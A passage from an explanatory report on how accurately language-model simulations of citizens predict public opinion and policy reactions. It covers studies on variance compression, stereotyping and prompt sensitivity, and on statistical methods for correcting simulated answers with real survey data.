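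A Senate race is also about the easiest local question to simulate, because voters choose between two familiar parties and the 2024 result shows how each state leans. The test doesn't cover questions without these advantages, such as a town's view of a bus lane. Dimock notes that the rising cost of good polling has left some states and localities without reliable data. Officials there have the most reason to use a simulation, but without that data they are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

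Simulations are even less accurate for small groups, and they can be wrong about large groups too. THESEUS's errors averaged 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the simulated members of each party were too evenly divided. These errors partly cancelled in the total. Simulated respondents in the Senate test also understated demographic differences, though they got the direction of most of them right. Verasight found the largest errors among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Kennedy and colleagues found that accuracy falls substantially for less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. This contradicts the common sales argument that simulation is most useful for people pollsters struggle to reach.

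In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven topics that included health, employment and crime. The models' answers for groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment were less accurate than a simple baseline that gave every group the survey's average answer.

The baseline has an advantage because it starts from a real survey total and the models don't. A model that overstated support by eight points in every group would do worse than the baseline even if it got every difference between groups right. But the models also rarely identified which groups differed most, and they were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Many social policies target these groups. An official who has a survey of the whole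 population and wants to know what unemployed people think would do better on average to use the national figure than to ask a model to simulate them.

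## In what ways do simulated people differ from real ones?

Many of a simulation's errors are systematic, so an official can't reduce them by running it several times and averaging the results. Across models and countries, simulated people vary too little, follow the stereotypes of their group, lean towards certain opinions and know too much. Their answers can also change when someone rearranges the prompt.

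### The "funhouse mirrors" study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reports 19 studies that compared digital twins with the people they represent. The 1,784 participants came from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, so each had already answered more than 500 questions, over half of them about personality. They returned to answer new questions covering 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers then put each person's earlier answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1 and asked the resulting twin the same new questions. People gave the new answers between April and June 2025, too late for them to be in the model's training text.

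The researchers measured accuracy by how far apart the person's and the twin's answers were. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six and scores 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

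| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with an empty persona | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model with all 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding 500 of a person's answers to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.014 over an empty persona, which is a prompt with no information about the person. It raised accuracy by 0.002 over a prompt with the 14 demographic facts, a difference that could be chance. The correlation improved more, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

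Correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the full twins' answers rank the two people correctly. Compared with demographic personas, full twins might therefore help an official a little in judging who would be more receptive to a policy, but hardly at all in predicting whether a given person would agree with it.

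The twins' average answers also differed from the real averages by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying roughly ten real people would produce a similar error.

Park and colleagues got much better results on the General Social Survey, where their twins clearly beat demographic personas. Their newer model may not be the main reason, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and did no better overall. The questions probably mattered more. Park and colleagues used long interviews and surveys to predict answers to a general attitudes survey, while Peng and colleagues used mostly personality tests to predict reactions to unfamiliar situations.

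A further comparison suggests that much of the problem was missing background information about each person, which a better language model couldn't supply. Peng and colleagues gave a conventional machine-learning program the same 500 answers and also trained it on up to 650 people's real responses to the question it had to predict. Its correlation still stayed below 0.29.

### Too little variety

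The twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the empty persona's answers than to those of the people they were meant to copy. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model starts from its own default answer and that personal information moves it in roughly the right direction, but not far enough.

This problem, variance compression, is older than digital twins. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee 2024), ChatGPT played different personas and rated how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, but its individual ratings varied less than those of real respondents.

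Models probably leave out less common views partly because of how they learn. In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that standard training favours the most probable continuation of a text. A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers. For 500 simulated people, these lists became more different from one another in the middle layers, then more alike in the later ones, shortly before the answer. When the researchers added signals for each person's identity directly to the layers, the lists stayed different and the answers moved closer to those in the World Values Survey. This supports their explanation, although they tested only fairly small open models.

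When simulated people's opinions vary less than real people's, minority views are hidden from policymakers. Suppose 85% of pensioners would accept an online-only application for a benefit, and the other 15% oppose it because they can't use the internet. A model that gives nearly every simulated pensioner the most common answer might show 98% in favour. An official would see a consensus and might not think to keep a paper form.

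### Stereotypes

When the twins moved away from the model's default answers, they mostly moved towards what their demographics would suggest. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people they're based on*, a copy of the journal's press release, gives the example of a twin that answers as an average "woman" instead of an individual woman. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because, when a prompt lists someone's identity, the model treats it as the explanation for everything the person thinks, which exaggerates differences between groups and ignores differences within them.

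When models simulate Americans' political views, party is the strongest stereotype they use. Shor and colleagues gave models the profiles of real participants in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study and asked 30 policy questions on issues including abortion, guns and health care. The models relied heavily on each person's party, and the researchers found much less evidence that the models used the other facts in the profiles accurately.

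Shor and colleagues placed real and simulated participants on a single left-right scale, much as ideal-point models do with legislators. Of 27 language models, 26 produced Democrats and Republicans who were further apart than the real ones, and the median cloud-based model more than tripled the gap. People land far from the centre of such a scale when nearly all their answers lean the same way. A real Republican may want both a border wall and a larger Medicaid programme, but simulated partisans hold such mixed views too rarely.

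A model that relies on stereotypes should be least accurate about people who don't fit them, and the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo partly support this. It picked the side that most Black Republicans supported on only half of the 30 questions, compared with 80% for all Republicans and 90% for Black Democrats. But its average error for Black Republicans was 26.9 points, slightly lower than the 29.5 points for all Republicans. The survey also included only 121 Black Republicans, and if they were closely divided on many questions, the majority side would be hard to pick. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the model was badly wrong about Republicans in general, and more often got the majority's side wrong for Black Republicans.

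### Why a simulated public can look right

The errors that compression and stereotyping cause in each group can cancel out in the total. If a population is half left-wing and half right-wing, and 60% of the left and 40% of the right support a measure, total support is 50%. A simulation that puts support at 90% on the left and 10% on the right also gives a total of 50%.

The variance of answers to a yes-or-no question depends only on the overall share who say yes, so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in both cases. In the real population, 0.24 of that is disagreement inside the two groups and 0.01 is the difference between them. In the simulation, the figures are 0.09 and 0.16. Whenever the overall share is right, any disagreement missing inside the groups must appear as a larger gap between them. The official would see two sharply opposed groups and might drop the measure as too divisive, without noticing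 that four in ten people on the right would support it.

Simulations of people in three countries had a similar result. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used real choices between pairs of policy proposals by 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil. They gave open models, including Google's Gemma 4, each person's age, sex and left-right position, and had the models choose between the same pairs. A separate program used the choices to draw a two-dimensional map of each population that shows how much people's preferences differ.

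The simulated people's positions had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance of real people's positions. Measured by standard deviation, even the most varied simulated public was only about a third as spread out as the real one. Using demographics and map positions, a program could tell left from right 92.5% of the time for one model's simulated Chileans, compared with 67.4% for real ones. But that model picked the proposal that the real person had chosen only 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance. In a follow-up experiment, the models scored between 53% and 61% on a set of choices held back for testing, while picking the proposal that was more popular among real Chileans scored 68%.

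A chart of this simulated public would leave out most of the other ways in which people's priorities differ, including disagreements among people on the same side. It would still look convincing because it would show left and right on the expected sides of each issue. The personas contained only three facts, which limits how varied they could be, and richer ones might do better. Many commercial personas contain more, but Peng and colleagues still found compression with 500 answers per person.

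### Are group differences too large or too small?

In a Pew report, Smith found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. But in Verasight's THESEUS test, the differences between parties were too small because the simulated members of each party were too evenly divided.

The way the researchers built the personas may explain this. Pew's profiles came from real participants, whereas the politics of the people in THESEUS were themselves predictions. If those predictions don't fit together as they would in a real person, some simulated Democrats will have the ideology or voting history of a Republican. For example, if this is true of a quarter of them, and the model predicts 90% support among consistent Democrats and 10% among the others, overall support among Democrats would be 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70%, even though the model's predictions for individuals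 are strongly stereotyped.

Other evidence fits this explanation. Shor and colleagues used the parties that real people had reported, and their models exaggerated the gap. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia removed the left-right position from the prompt, the division between the simulated left and right almost disappeared. So the size of the gap depends heavily on which political facts the prompt contains and whether they are accurate.

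Whether a model gives probabilities or a single answer may also matter. THESEUS gave a probability for each option, which can show disagreement within a group. A model that has to choose one option tends to give the same answer for everyone in a group, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

None of these studies tests the explanation directly. Pew's and Verasight's findings concern different kinds of groups and come from different models and questions. A fair test would have one model simulate the same people twice, once given their real party and once given a predicted one. Until someone runs that test, officials shouldn't treat the size of a simulated gap between groups as evidence of how divided they really are.

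### A lean towards certain opinions

Chen and colleagues found that models leaned left when voting on parliamentary motions. Peng and colleagues found other leanings that are harder to place on a left-right scale. Compared with the people they represented, digital twins were more inclined to believe that people are fair and trustworthy, more willing to pay taxes to improve health care for everyone, and more favourable to government regulation of fees and surcharges. They were also more accepting of algorithms in hiring and thought online ad targeting was less intrusive.

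These leanings could come from the training text, from the later training stage in which people rate the model's answers, or from a company's standing instructions to its model. Whatever their source, they would mislead a government on the policies where the model has a default opinion. A ministry that wanted to use software to screen job applicants might conclude from a simulation that the public objects to this less than it does. A finance ministry might overestimate support for a health tax.

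Officials can't correct for a left-leaning bias by subtracting a few points from the left, because the errors don't always favor the same side. In Verasight's first report, as quoted by FlowingData, even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump. But Verasight's 2026 Senate simulation leaned too Republican.

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, probably because the training text contains more writing by and about such people. If a government consulted a simulation about a cut to benefits, the answers would therefore be least reliable for the people who stand to lose most.

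### Too much knowledge

When a question had a correct answer, the twins tended to know it, while people often didn't. Peng and colleagues call this hyper-rationality, and it also affected the twins' choices. For example, people are more likely to choose an option when a similar but clearly worse one is added to the menu, or when it falls in the middle and looks like a compromise. The twins showed neither effect.

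Twins did show a strong tendency to stick with the default option in a classic experiment, but not in a newly designed one. This is probably due to leakage, since the training text describes the classic experiment and its result. An official who tests an automatic enrolment scheme on twins could therefore get the right answer for a familiar design but miss the effect in a new one.

Simulated people also rarely say they don't know. In Verasight's first test, the best model almost never answered "don't know" about Trump, while about 3% of real people did. That gap is small, but it would be much larger for an obscure regulation. Suppose 40% of people support a new rule, 30% oppose it and 30% don't know. If simulated people always choose a side, and those who should answer "don't know" split in the same proportion as the rest, the simulation would show 57% support (40 ÷ 70). An official would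 see a majority that understands and supports the rule, and might not explain it to the public.

In THESEUS, Morris and colleagues told the model what share of "don't know" answers to expect. This makes the totals more realistic, but officials can't use it to find out how many people understand a particular measure.

Experience with real people doesn't help much in predicting how digital twins will behave. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly academics and managers, to predict the average results of five of their experiments. The effect on real people fell within the range of the experts' predictions in all five, but the effect on the twins fell outside it in three.

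### Same facts, different answers

Unlike a real person's opinions, a simulated person's answers can depend on whether the prompt mentions their age before their race. In their reordering test, Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the facts about 200 survey participants in 100 random orders. On 13 of the 30 policy questions, the highest and lowest totals were at least ten points apart. Support for cutting police spending ranged from 36% to 52%, and support for joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, ranged from 44% to 58%, so the order could change whether a majority supported either policy.

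These are the extremes of 100 attempts. For most questions the standard deviation was about two points, so a typical order gave a total close to the average. Some of the variation might have occurred without reordering. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model. But an official who runs a simulation once can't tell whether the result is typical or extreme.

Newer models are sensitive to order too. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia swapped the two proposals, so that option A became option B, between 12% and 31% of the models' choices changed. Gemma and Qwen tended to choose the first proposal, and Ministral the second. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from word choice, didn't solve the problem, because a model can still favour the first option every time.

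The original prompts gave each person's political position as a number without saying which end of the scale was left. On Chilean proposals, the simulated left and right tended to disagree in the opposite direction from the real left and right, with a correlation of −0.44. After the researchers added that 1 meant extreme left and 10 extreme right, the correlation rose to 0.41. The change altered 28% of the choices but raised agreement with the real individuals by only about four points. It also made the simulated Chileans even less varied.

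Adding information to the prompt doesn't reliably make simulations accurate either. In Verasight's second test, which Morris, Leff and Enns describe in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the simulation was still off by 11.3 points on immigration despite having extra facts about each person. A government could therefore get opposite advice on a closely contested policy from two simulations of the same public, even if both used the same model and accurate facts.

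## Can a simulation foresee the reaction to a policy nobody has seen yet?

A ministry preparing an announcement wants to know how opinion will change once people hear it, and the reaction claim is that a simulation can predict this. The old polls in a model's training text help little, because nobody has polled, for example, a road charge that officials drafted last week. The charge also has no settled description yet, since the ministry may call it funding for buses while newspapers call it a tax on drivers, and the price may change the night before the launch.

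People also take cues from politicians and from one another. Suppose government supporters and opposition supporters are each 40% of voters, and the other 20% support neither. At first, 60% of government supporters and half of everyone else favor the charge, so total support is 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 54%. If the opposition leader then campaigns against it and support among opposition voters falls to 30%, total support drops to 46%. A simulation could predict every group's first reaction correctly and still miss the eventual majority against the charge, because that majority depended on a decision the opposition leader had not yet made.

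### Forecasting the results of experiments

Experiments are still the closest thing to a test of such forecasts. An experiment shows a message or policy to one randomly chosen group and not to another, and the difference between the two groups' answers is the treatment effect. A model can simulate both groups' answers, so researchers can compare the effect it predicts with the real one.

In the first large test of this kind, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects on 105,165 people (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, working paper, 2024). The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the correlation was similarly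 high for unpublished experiments that GPT-4 could not have read about.

A high correlation can hide errors in the size of effects, since a model that doubled every real effect would still have a perfect correlation of 1. *Nature* published the final version of the study in 2026, and Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's gave better results than using either alone.

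GPT-4 did worse on two things that governments care about. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* lists low correlations for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, and for differences in effect between demographic groups. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues found a similar weakness when they repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a benefit reform might reassure pensioners but alarm carers.

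The system in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) did better, predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. It was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics literature, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reduced that risk by testing each model without web access, and only on papers whose results first became public after the model's training cutoff. The models forecast the results from the plans that economists often register before running a trial. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026.

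| Method, for the 862 effects | Median miss | Average miss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

The misses are in standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so Astra's average miss is about 5 points and its median miss is under 3. Always predicting no effect gave a squared error of 0.040, nearly double Astra's. Some of Astra's error came from sampling noise in the trials, since each one studied a limited number of people.

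Astra also exaggerated far less than GPT-4. When Astra forecast that one effect would be 0.10 larger than another, the real difference was about 0.086 on average. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the real effect 80% of the time. The ranges did so about that often, and they were wider for effects that proved harder to predict. Forecasts were more accurate when the registered plan was longer, so an official with a full draft would probably get a better forecast than one with a single-sentence idea.

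However, the model in Vivalt's study read the plan and estimated the effect directly, rather than simulating a public. Jang, Kim and Lee found that GPT-4o was better at describing a population's answers than at role-playing its members. An official may therefore do better to ask a strong model for a forecast than to have it play a thousand citizens, though none of these studies compared the two approaches on the same new trials.

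A trial is also simpler than a national announcement. Researchers give the treatment to some people while politics continues as usual, and no opposition party campaigns against it. Most of the papers in Vivalt's pool reported randomised trials, though the pool also included studies of two policies already in force, bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food assistance.

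### Realistic answers can hide a wrong effect

Vendors usually validate a simulation by comparing its answers with a survey, because they rarely have experimental results to use instead. The comparison is weak evidence of how well the simulation predicts effects. Suppose 50% of people support a charge after reading one announcement and 56% after reading another. A simulation that gives 53% for both announcements is only three points off each time, but it misses the six-point effect. One that gives 70% and 76% is 20 points off each time but gets the effect exactly right.

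The digital twins that Toubia and colleagues built from the Twin-2K-500 data reached 72% accuracy on answers held back for testing, or 88% after adjusting for how consistently people repeat their own answers. Yet they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects, as Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) note in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, the first version of their "funhouse mirrors" paper. The experiments were also well known, so the model's training data may have included them.

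*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) measured how accurately models predict individual answers and treatment effects, using the same simulated people for both. Three small models from 2024 and 2025 simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging climate action. The researchers compared the models with two simple regressions fitted to real answers. The models were almost as accurate as the regressions on individual answers, with average errors of 24 to 26 points, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. On treatment effects, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4.

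The simulated effects were barely more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic, with a correlation of 0.10. Li and Ji tuned for realism by choosing the prompt that best matched people who had seen no message, which is all an official could do before an announcement. That prompt increased the error in the effect for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, Claude's error on climate action rose from 8 points to 44. A different prompt, which had the model reason from values to beliefs to actions, reduced the error in eight of the nine, but a check on realism would not reliably have picked it.

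The largest errors concerned what people did rather than what they thought. Among real participants, belief in climate change was barely correlated with taking action (0.11). Among GPT's simulated participants, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. A government using such a simulation could conclude that an information campaign will change behaviour because it changes opinions.

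### The Shin-Kori deliberation

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In a deliberative poll, a panel of citizens studies and discusses an issue, and the organisers survey the panel along the way. Among panel members who chose a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. The panel recommended resuming.

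Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, repeated these steps with six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. They built 498 simulated participants from the first survey's records, giving each the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. The simulated participants read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

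| Share for resuming construction | Real panel | Six models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After the information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After the discussion | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting, the opposite of the real result. The best model missed the final figure by 10 points, while assuming that the panel's first answers would not change would have missed it by 2.2.

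Part of the failure was that the models misjudged how much each group supported resuming. They usually identified which of two groups was keener if the real difference was above five points, but their figures for each group were off by 10 to 32 points on average. Reading the summaries then lowered support for resuming in five of the six models, by up to 28 points, while the real panel's support rose slightly.

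The simulated participants also had little influence on one another. The researchers reran the debates as monologues, in which each participant saw only its own earlier statements. The final shares differed from those of the debates between agents by at most nine points, and neither version matched the panel in any model. In a separate test, the researchers gave the simulated participants one argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. In every model, fewer changed sides when the researchers attributed the argument to another participant than when they gave no source. When they presented it as the participant's own previous statement, 81% to 93% changed sides.

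Jang, Min and colleagues also simulated discussions of eight other Korean policy questions, starting some groups with everyone on one side, some with everyone on the other and some evenly split. On six of the seven questions they could compare, the groups ended up close together wherever they had started, and on the side that most simulated people had already chosen in a survey. The changes of opinion seem to come from the models drifting towards a favoured answer during the debate, even though they look like persuasion.

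Knowing about the case didn't help the models. When asked directly, without a persona, all six correctly said that the panel had recommended resuming. Renaming the plant brought no model more than two points closer to the real result.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simulations. The real session lasted three days and had experts and moderators, while the simulated participants knew only five facts about the people they played. The measure also leaves out anyone undecided, so it can't show how many people the deliberation helped to decide. But a ministry could cheaply build simulations with these limits, and their results would have indicated that an informed public wanted the reactors halted.

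### Simulating the whole political process

Some researchers simulate the public along with the politicians and lobbyists who shape a policy's reception. In PoliticalSim, Onami and colleagues ran their 100 fictional bills through committees, budget negotiations, lobbying and a final vote. The share that became law depended heavily on the model, at 52% with Google's Gemma 4, 68% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 74% with Qwen3 and 90% with Llama 3.1.

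The models also gave conflicting results when Onami and colleagues switched off one part of the system at a time to measure its effect. Party discipline raised the share of bills enacted by about 20 percentage points with Gemma and 18 with gpt-oss, but lowered it by 12 with Qwen and 3 with Llama. A government using the simulation to decide whether to enforce the party line on a difficult bill would get opposite answers depending on the model. In simulations of real elections, the best of the four models correctly identified the party that won the most seats in only two of seven countries, even though its prompts included the previous election's results.

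*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyCast, which contains 1,260 AI policies and compares forecasts with real outcomes. The models forecast from evidence dated before each decision. One task was to predict whether each of 99 bills had passed. Methods are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of adopted bills and the share of failed bills they predict correctly, so guessing gives 0.50.

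With only a bill's text, the models scored 0.80. A rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, since Congress passes very few AI bills (14 of the 558 that Le and colleagues counted). Adding earlier events, such as previous steps in the bill's history, raised the models' score to 0.89. All of that gain came from the roughly one-third of bills that had such events on record.

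These dates still don't fully rule out hindsight. In a check of 50 policies, 229 of the recorded events cited analyses published after the bill, and an analyst who knows the outcome may select the events that led to it. A system of several agents reached 0.96, but it used models trained after 64% of the bills.

Le and colleagues had language models predict which groups, such as chipmakers or AI laboratories, would gain or lose from a policy. With all three models they tried, one prompt covering all the groups predicted better than a separate agent for each group. Letting the agents exchange messages for 20 rounds did not consistently improve the predictions.

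They also tested whether the agents persuade one another. An agent took a given action 5.8% of the time without any proposal from a partner, 35.5% of the time after a partner's full pitch, and 40.5% of the time when the prompt only named the action as an option. Naming the action was enough to produce the increase, without any argument for it. A similar effect may explain some of the lobbying in PoliticalSim, where simulated legislators played by Qwen cast about 90% of their votes for a bill after hearing from the industries that would gain, and about 30% after hearing from those that would lose.

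In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They trained one version of Google's Gemma 3 for each of the three parties that went on to govern, using that party's manifesto. The three models then negotiated 22 policy areas, and the largest party's model drafted the agreement. Across three runs, 9.9% of the simulated provisions appeared in the real coalition agreement, 35.9% appeared in part and 54.2% were absent.

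Many of the simulated provisions absent from the real agreement had invented details, such as a target of 1.15% of national income for education. Some contradicted the agreement, including one that strengthened Unia, Belgium's equality body, whose role the real government wound down. Provisions with no basis in a manifesto or a party's opening position were absent 75% of the time, compared with 47% for pledges that survived the talks intact. An official could therefore discard provisions with no such basis before knowing the outcome.

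It is unclear how much the simulated negotiation adds, because Van Mulders and colleagues don't compare the result with a list of pledges copied straight from the manifestos. They also don't report how much of the real agreement the simulation predicted. Another language model did the grading, and no person checked its grades. Gemma 3 came out years after the agreement, and the list of topics was taken from the agreement itself.

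### Why a convincing simulation proves little

Larooij and Törnberg (2026), as cited by Le and colleagues, reviewed 35 studies of simulations built from language-model agents and found that 15 tested the simulations only by whether the results seemed plausible. Language models are trained to write plausible text, so they can pass that test even if their predictions are wrong.

The Shin-Kori researchers had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade debates between simulated citizens for justified arguments, respect, concern for the common good and responsiveness to others. Debates in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as the rest on every measure except concern for the common good. Monologues, in which the citizens didn't hear each other, scored at least as well as the debates on the first three measures. Someone reading the debate transcripts would see citizens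 reasoning together and could not tell that the final vote would have been much the same without the discussion.

The reasons a model gives for a policy can also be convincing but wrong. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, had six models write official justifications for 15 Romanian legislative changes. An AI judge compared these with the real justifications, and the three best models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5 for closeness. The models did well on routine bills, such as those that put an EU directive into national law. For bills with unusual political motives, they invented plausible reasons with no basis in the real case. These unusual bills are the ones likely to cause surprises, and officials don't need a simulation to explain the routine ones.

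Made-up arguments can still be useful if officials treat them as ideas to consider. Over a debate, the simulated Korean citizens nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Jang, Min and colleagues suggest that such simulations may be better used to raise arguments than to forecast, but they couldn't test whether the arguments matched the ones real people make.

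### Recording the forecast first

To test fairly whether a simulation can foresee the public's reaction, a ministry writes down the forecast before it announces the policy, for example that support will rise from 48% to 53%, with a likely range of 50% to 56%. It also records the exact model, the prompt, the survey question and the date of the follow-up survey, and gives all of this to someone outside the ministry. It surveys a random sample of people just before the announcement and another a few weeks later, asking both the same question.

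Recording the prompt stops anyone from trying several prompts afterwards and reporting only the best result. Recording the model matters because, as Bickley warns, companies can change or withdraw models without notice. The ministry should also choose in advance the simple guess that the forecast has to beat, such as "opinion won't change".

A guess that support won't change can be hard to beat. Suppose five announcements change support by −5, +2, 0, −1 and +3 points, and a simulation had predicted changes of −10, +6, +1, −4 and +8. The simulation ranked the announcements correctly and got the direction right every time support moved, but its average error was 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the guess of no change.

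Verasight recorded its Senate forecasts in advance, but they concerned an election between familiar parties, not a change in opinion after a new policy. Vivalt forecast the size of a change, but only after the results were public, so the validity of those forecasts depends on the models' stated training cutoffs and on a careful search for earlier leaks. Economists already file their plans in a public registry before a trial begins, and they could file a model's forecast with them. Governments that pilot a policy could do the same.

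## How can a simulation be checked and corrected with real answers?

The ministry can check a simulation's recorded forecast only after acting. If it can question a few hundred real people beforehand, it can use their answers to measure the simulation's error and remove most of it. The corrected result is usually only modestly better than those people's answers alone, because the improvement depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals.

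### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine many cheap machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. Their examples come from fields such as astronomy and ecology, but the simplest version is an old tool of survey statisticians, the difference estimator. With a simulated public it works like this:

1. The ministry puts its question to a random sample of real people.
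2. It simulates each of those same people and puts the same question to the simulations.
3. It subtracts the simulated average from the real one. The gap is an estimate of the simulation's error.
4. It simulates a much larger group from the same population and adds the gap to that group's average.

Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated people support a measure. Among 500 real people, 51% support it, but 60% of their simulations do. Simulated support is 9 points too high in this group, so the corrected figure for the 10,000 is 62 − 9 = 53%.

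This is two points above what the 500 people said. The simulations of those people were two points less favourable than the simulated public as a whole, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly sceptical, and the method adjusts for that.

The correction works however bad the model is, because a larger error produces a larger gap. But a bad model makes the result less precise. If each person and their simulation agree 70% of the time, the gap is zero for 70% of people and plus or minus one for the rest. Its variance is 0.30 − 0.09² = 0.292, and the standard error of the corrected figure is

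√(0.292 ÷ 500 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 10,000) = 2.5 points.

The standard error for the 500 people alone is √(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 500), or 2.2 percentage points, so the ministry would have done better to ignore the simulation.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight, λ (lambda), on the simulation:

estimate = real average + λ × (simulated average of the large group − simulated average of the sample)

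Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) gives the best λ as the covariance of the real and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated answers, kept between 0 and 1. In the example, 40.5% of people are in favour in both their real and simulated answers. If the real and simulated answers were unrelated, this would be 0.51 × 0.60 = 30.6%. The covariance is the difference, 0.099, which divided by 0.60 × 0.40 gives a λ of 0.41. The estimate becomes 51 + 0.41 × 2 = 51.8%, about as precise as a survey of 590 real people.

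The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of agreement.

| How often person and simulation agree | 500 people, plain correction | 500 people, tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | worth 310 | worth 520 |
| 70% | worth 410 | worth 590 |
| 80% | worth 610 | worth 770 |
| 90% | worth 1,200 | worth 1,350 |

Unrelated answers would agree half the time here, so agreement of 70% is weaker than it sounds. The twins in the "funhouse mirrors" study had a correlation of 0.2 with the people they represented. At that correlation, adding simulated answers to a survey of 500 people would make it only about as precise as a survey of 520. The 90 extra respondents in the 70% case would cost about $400 at the price Morris and colleagues gave for Verasight's interviews, $4,500 per 1,000.

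The saving would be larger for people who are expensive to reach, but Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, expect simulations to be less accurate for those people. They wrote the report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for American pollsters.

The method also depends on the real sample. If the 500 come from an opt-in panel that leans towards the government, the corrected figure will lean the same way. The ministry can't use the 500 answers to improve its prompt and then again for the correction, because the simulations would fit those people better than everyone else. If only 25 of the 500 are carers, the correction for carers rests on those 25. Someone also has to ask real people the question, so the method doesn't help a ministry that must keep its policy secret.

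Even so, an uncorrected simulation has an error of unknown size, and the errors in earlier sections were often above ten points. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) calls correction mandatory for this reason.

### How many people is a simulation worth?

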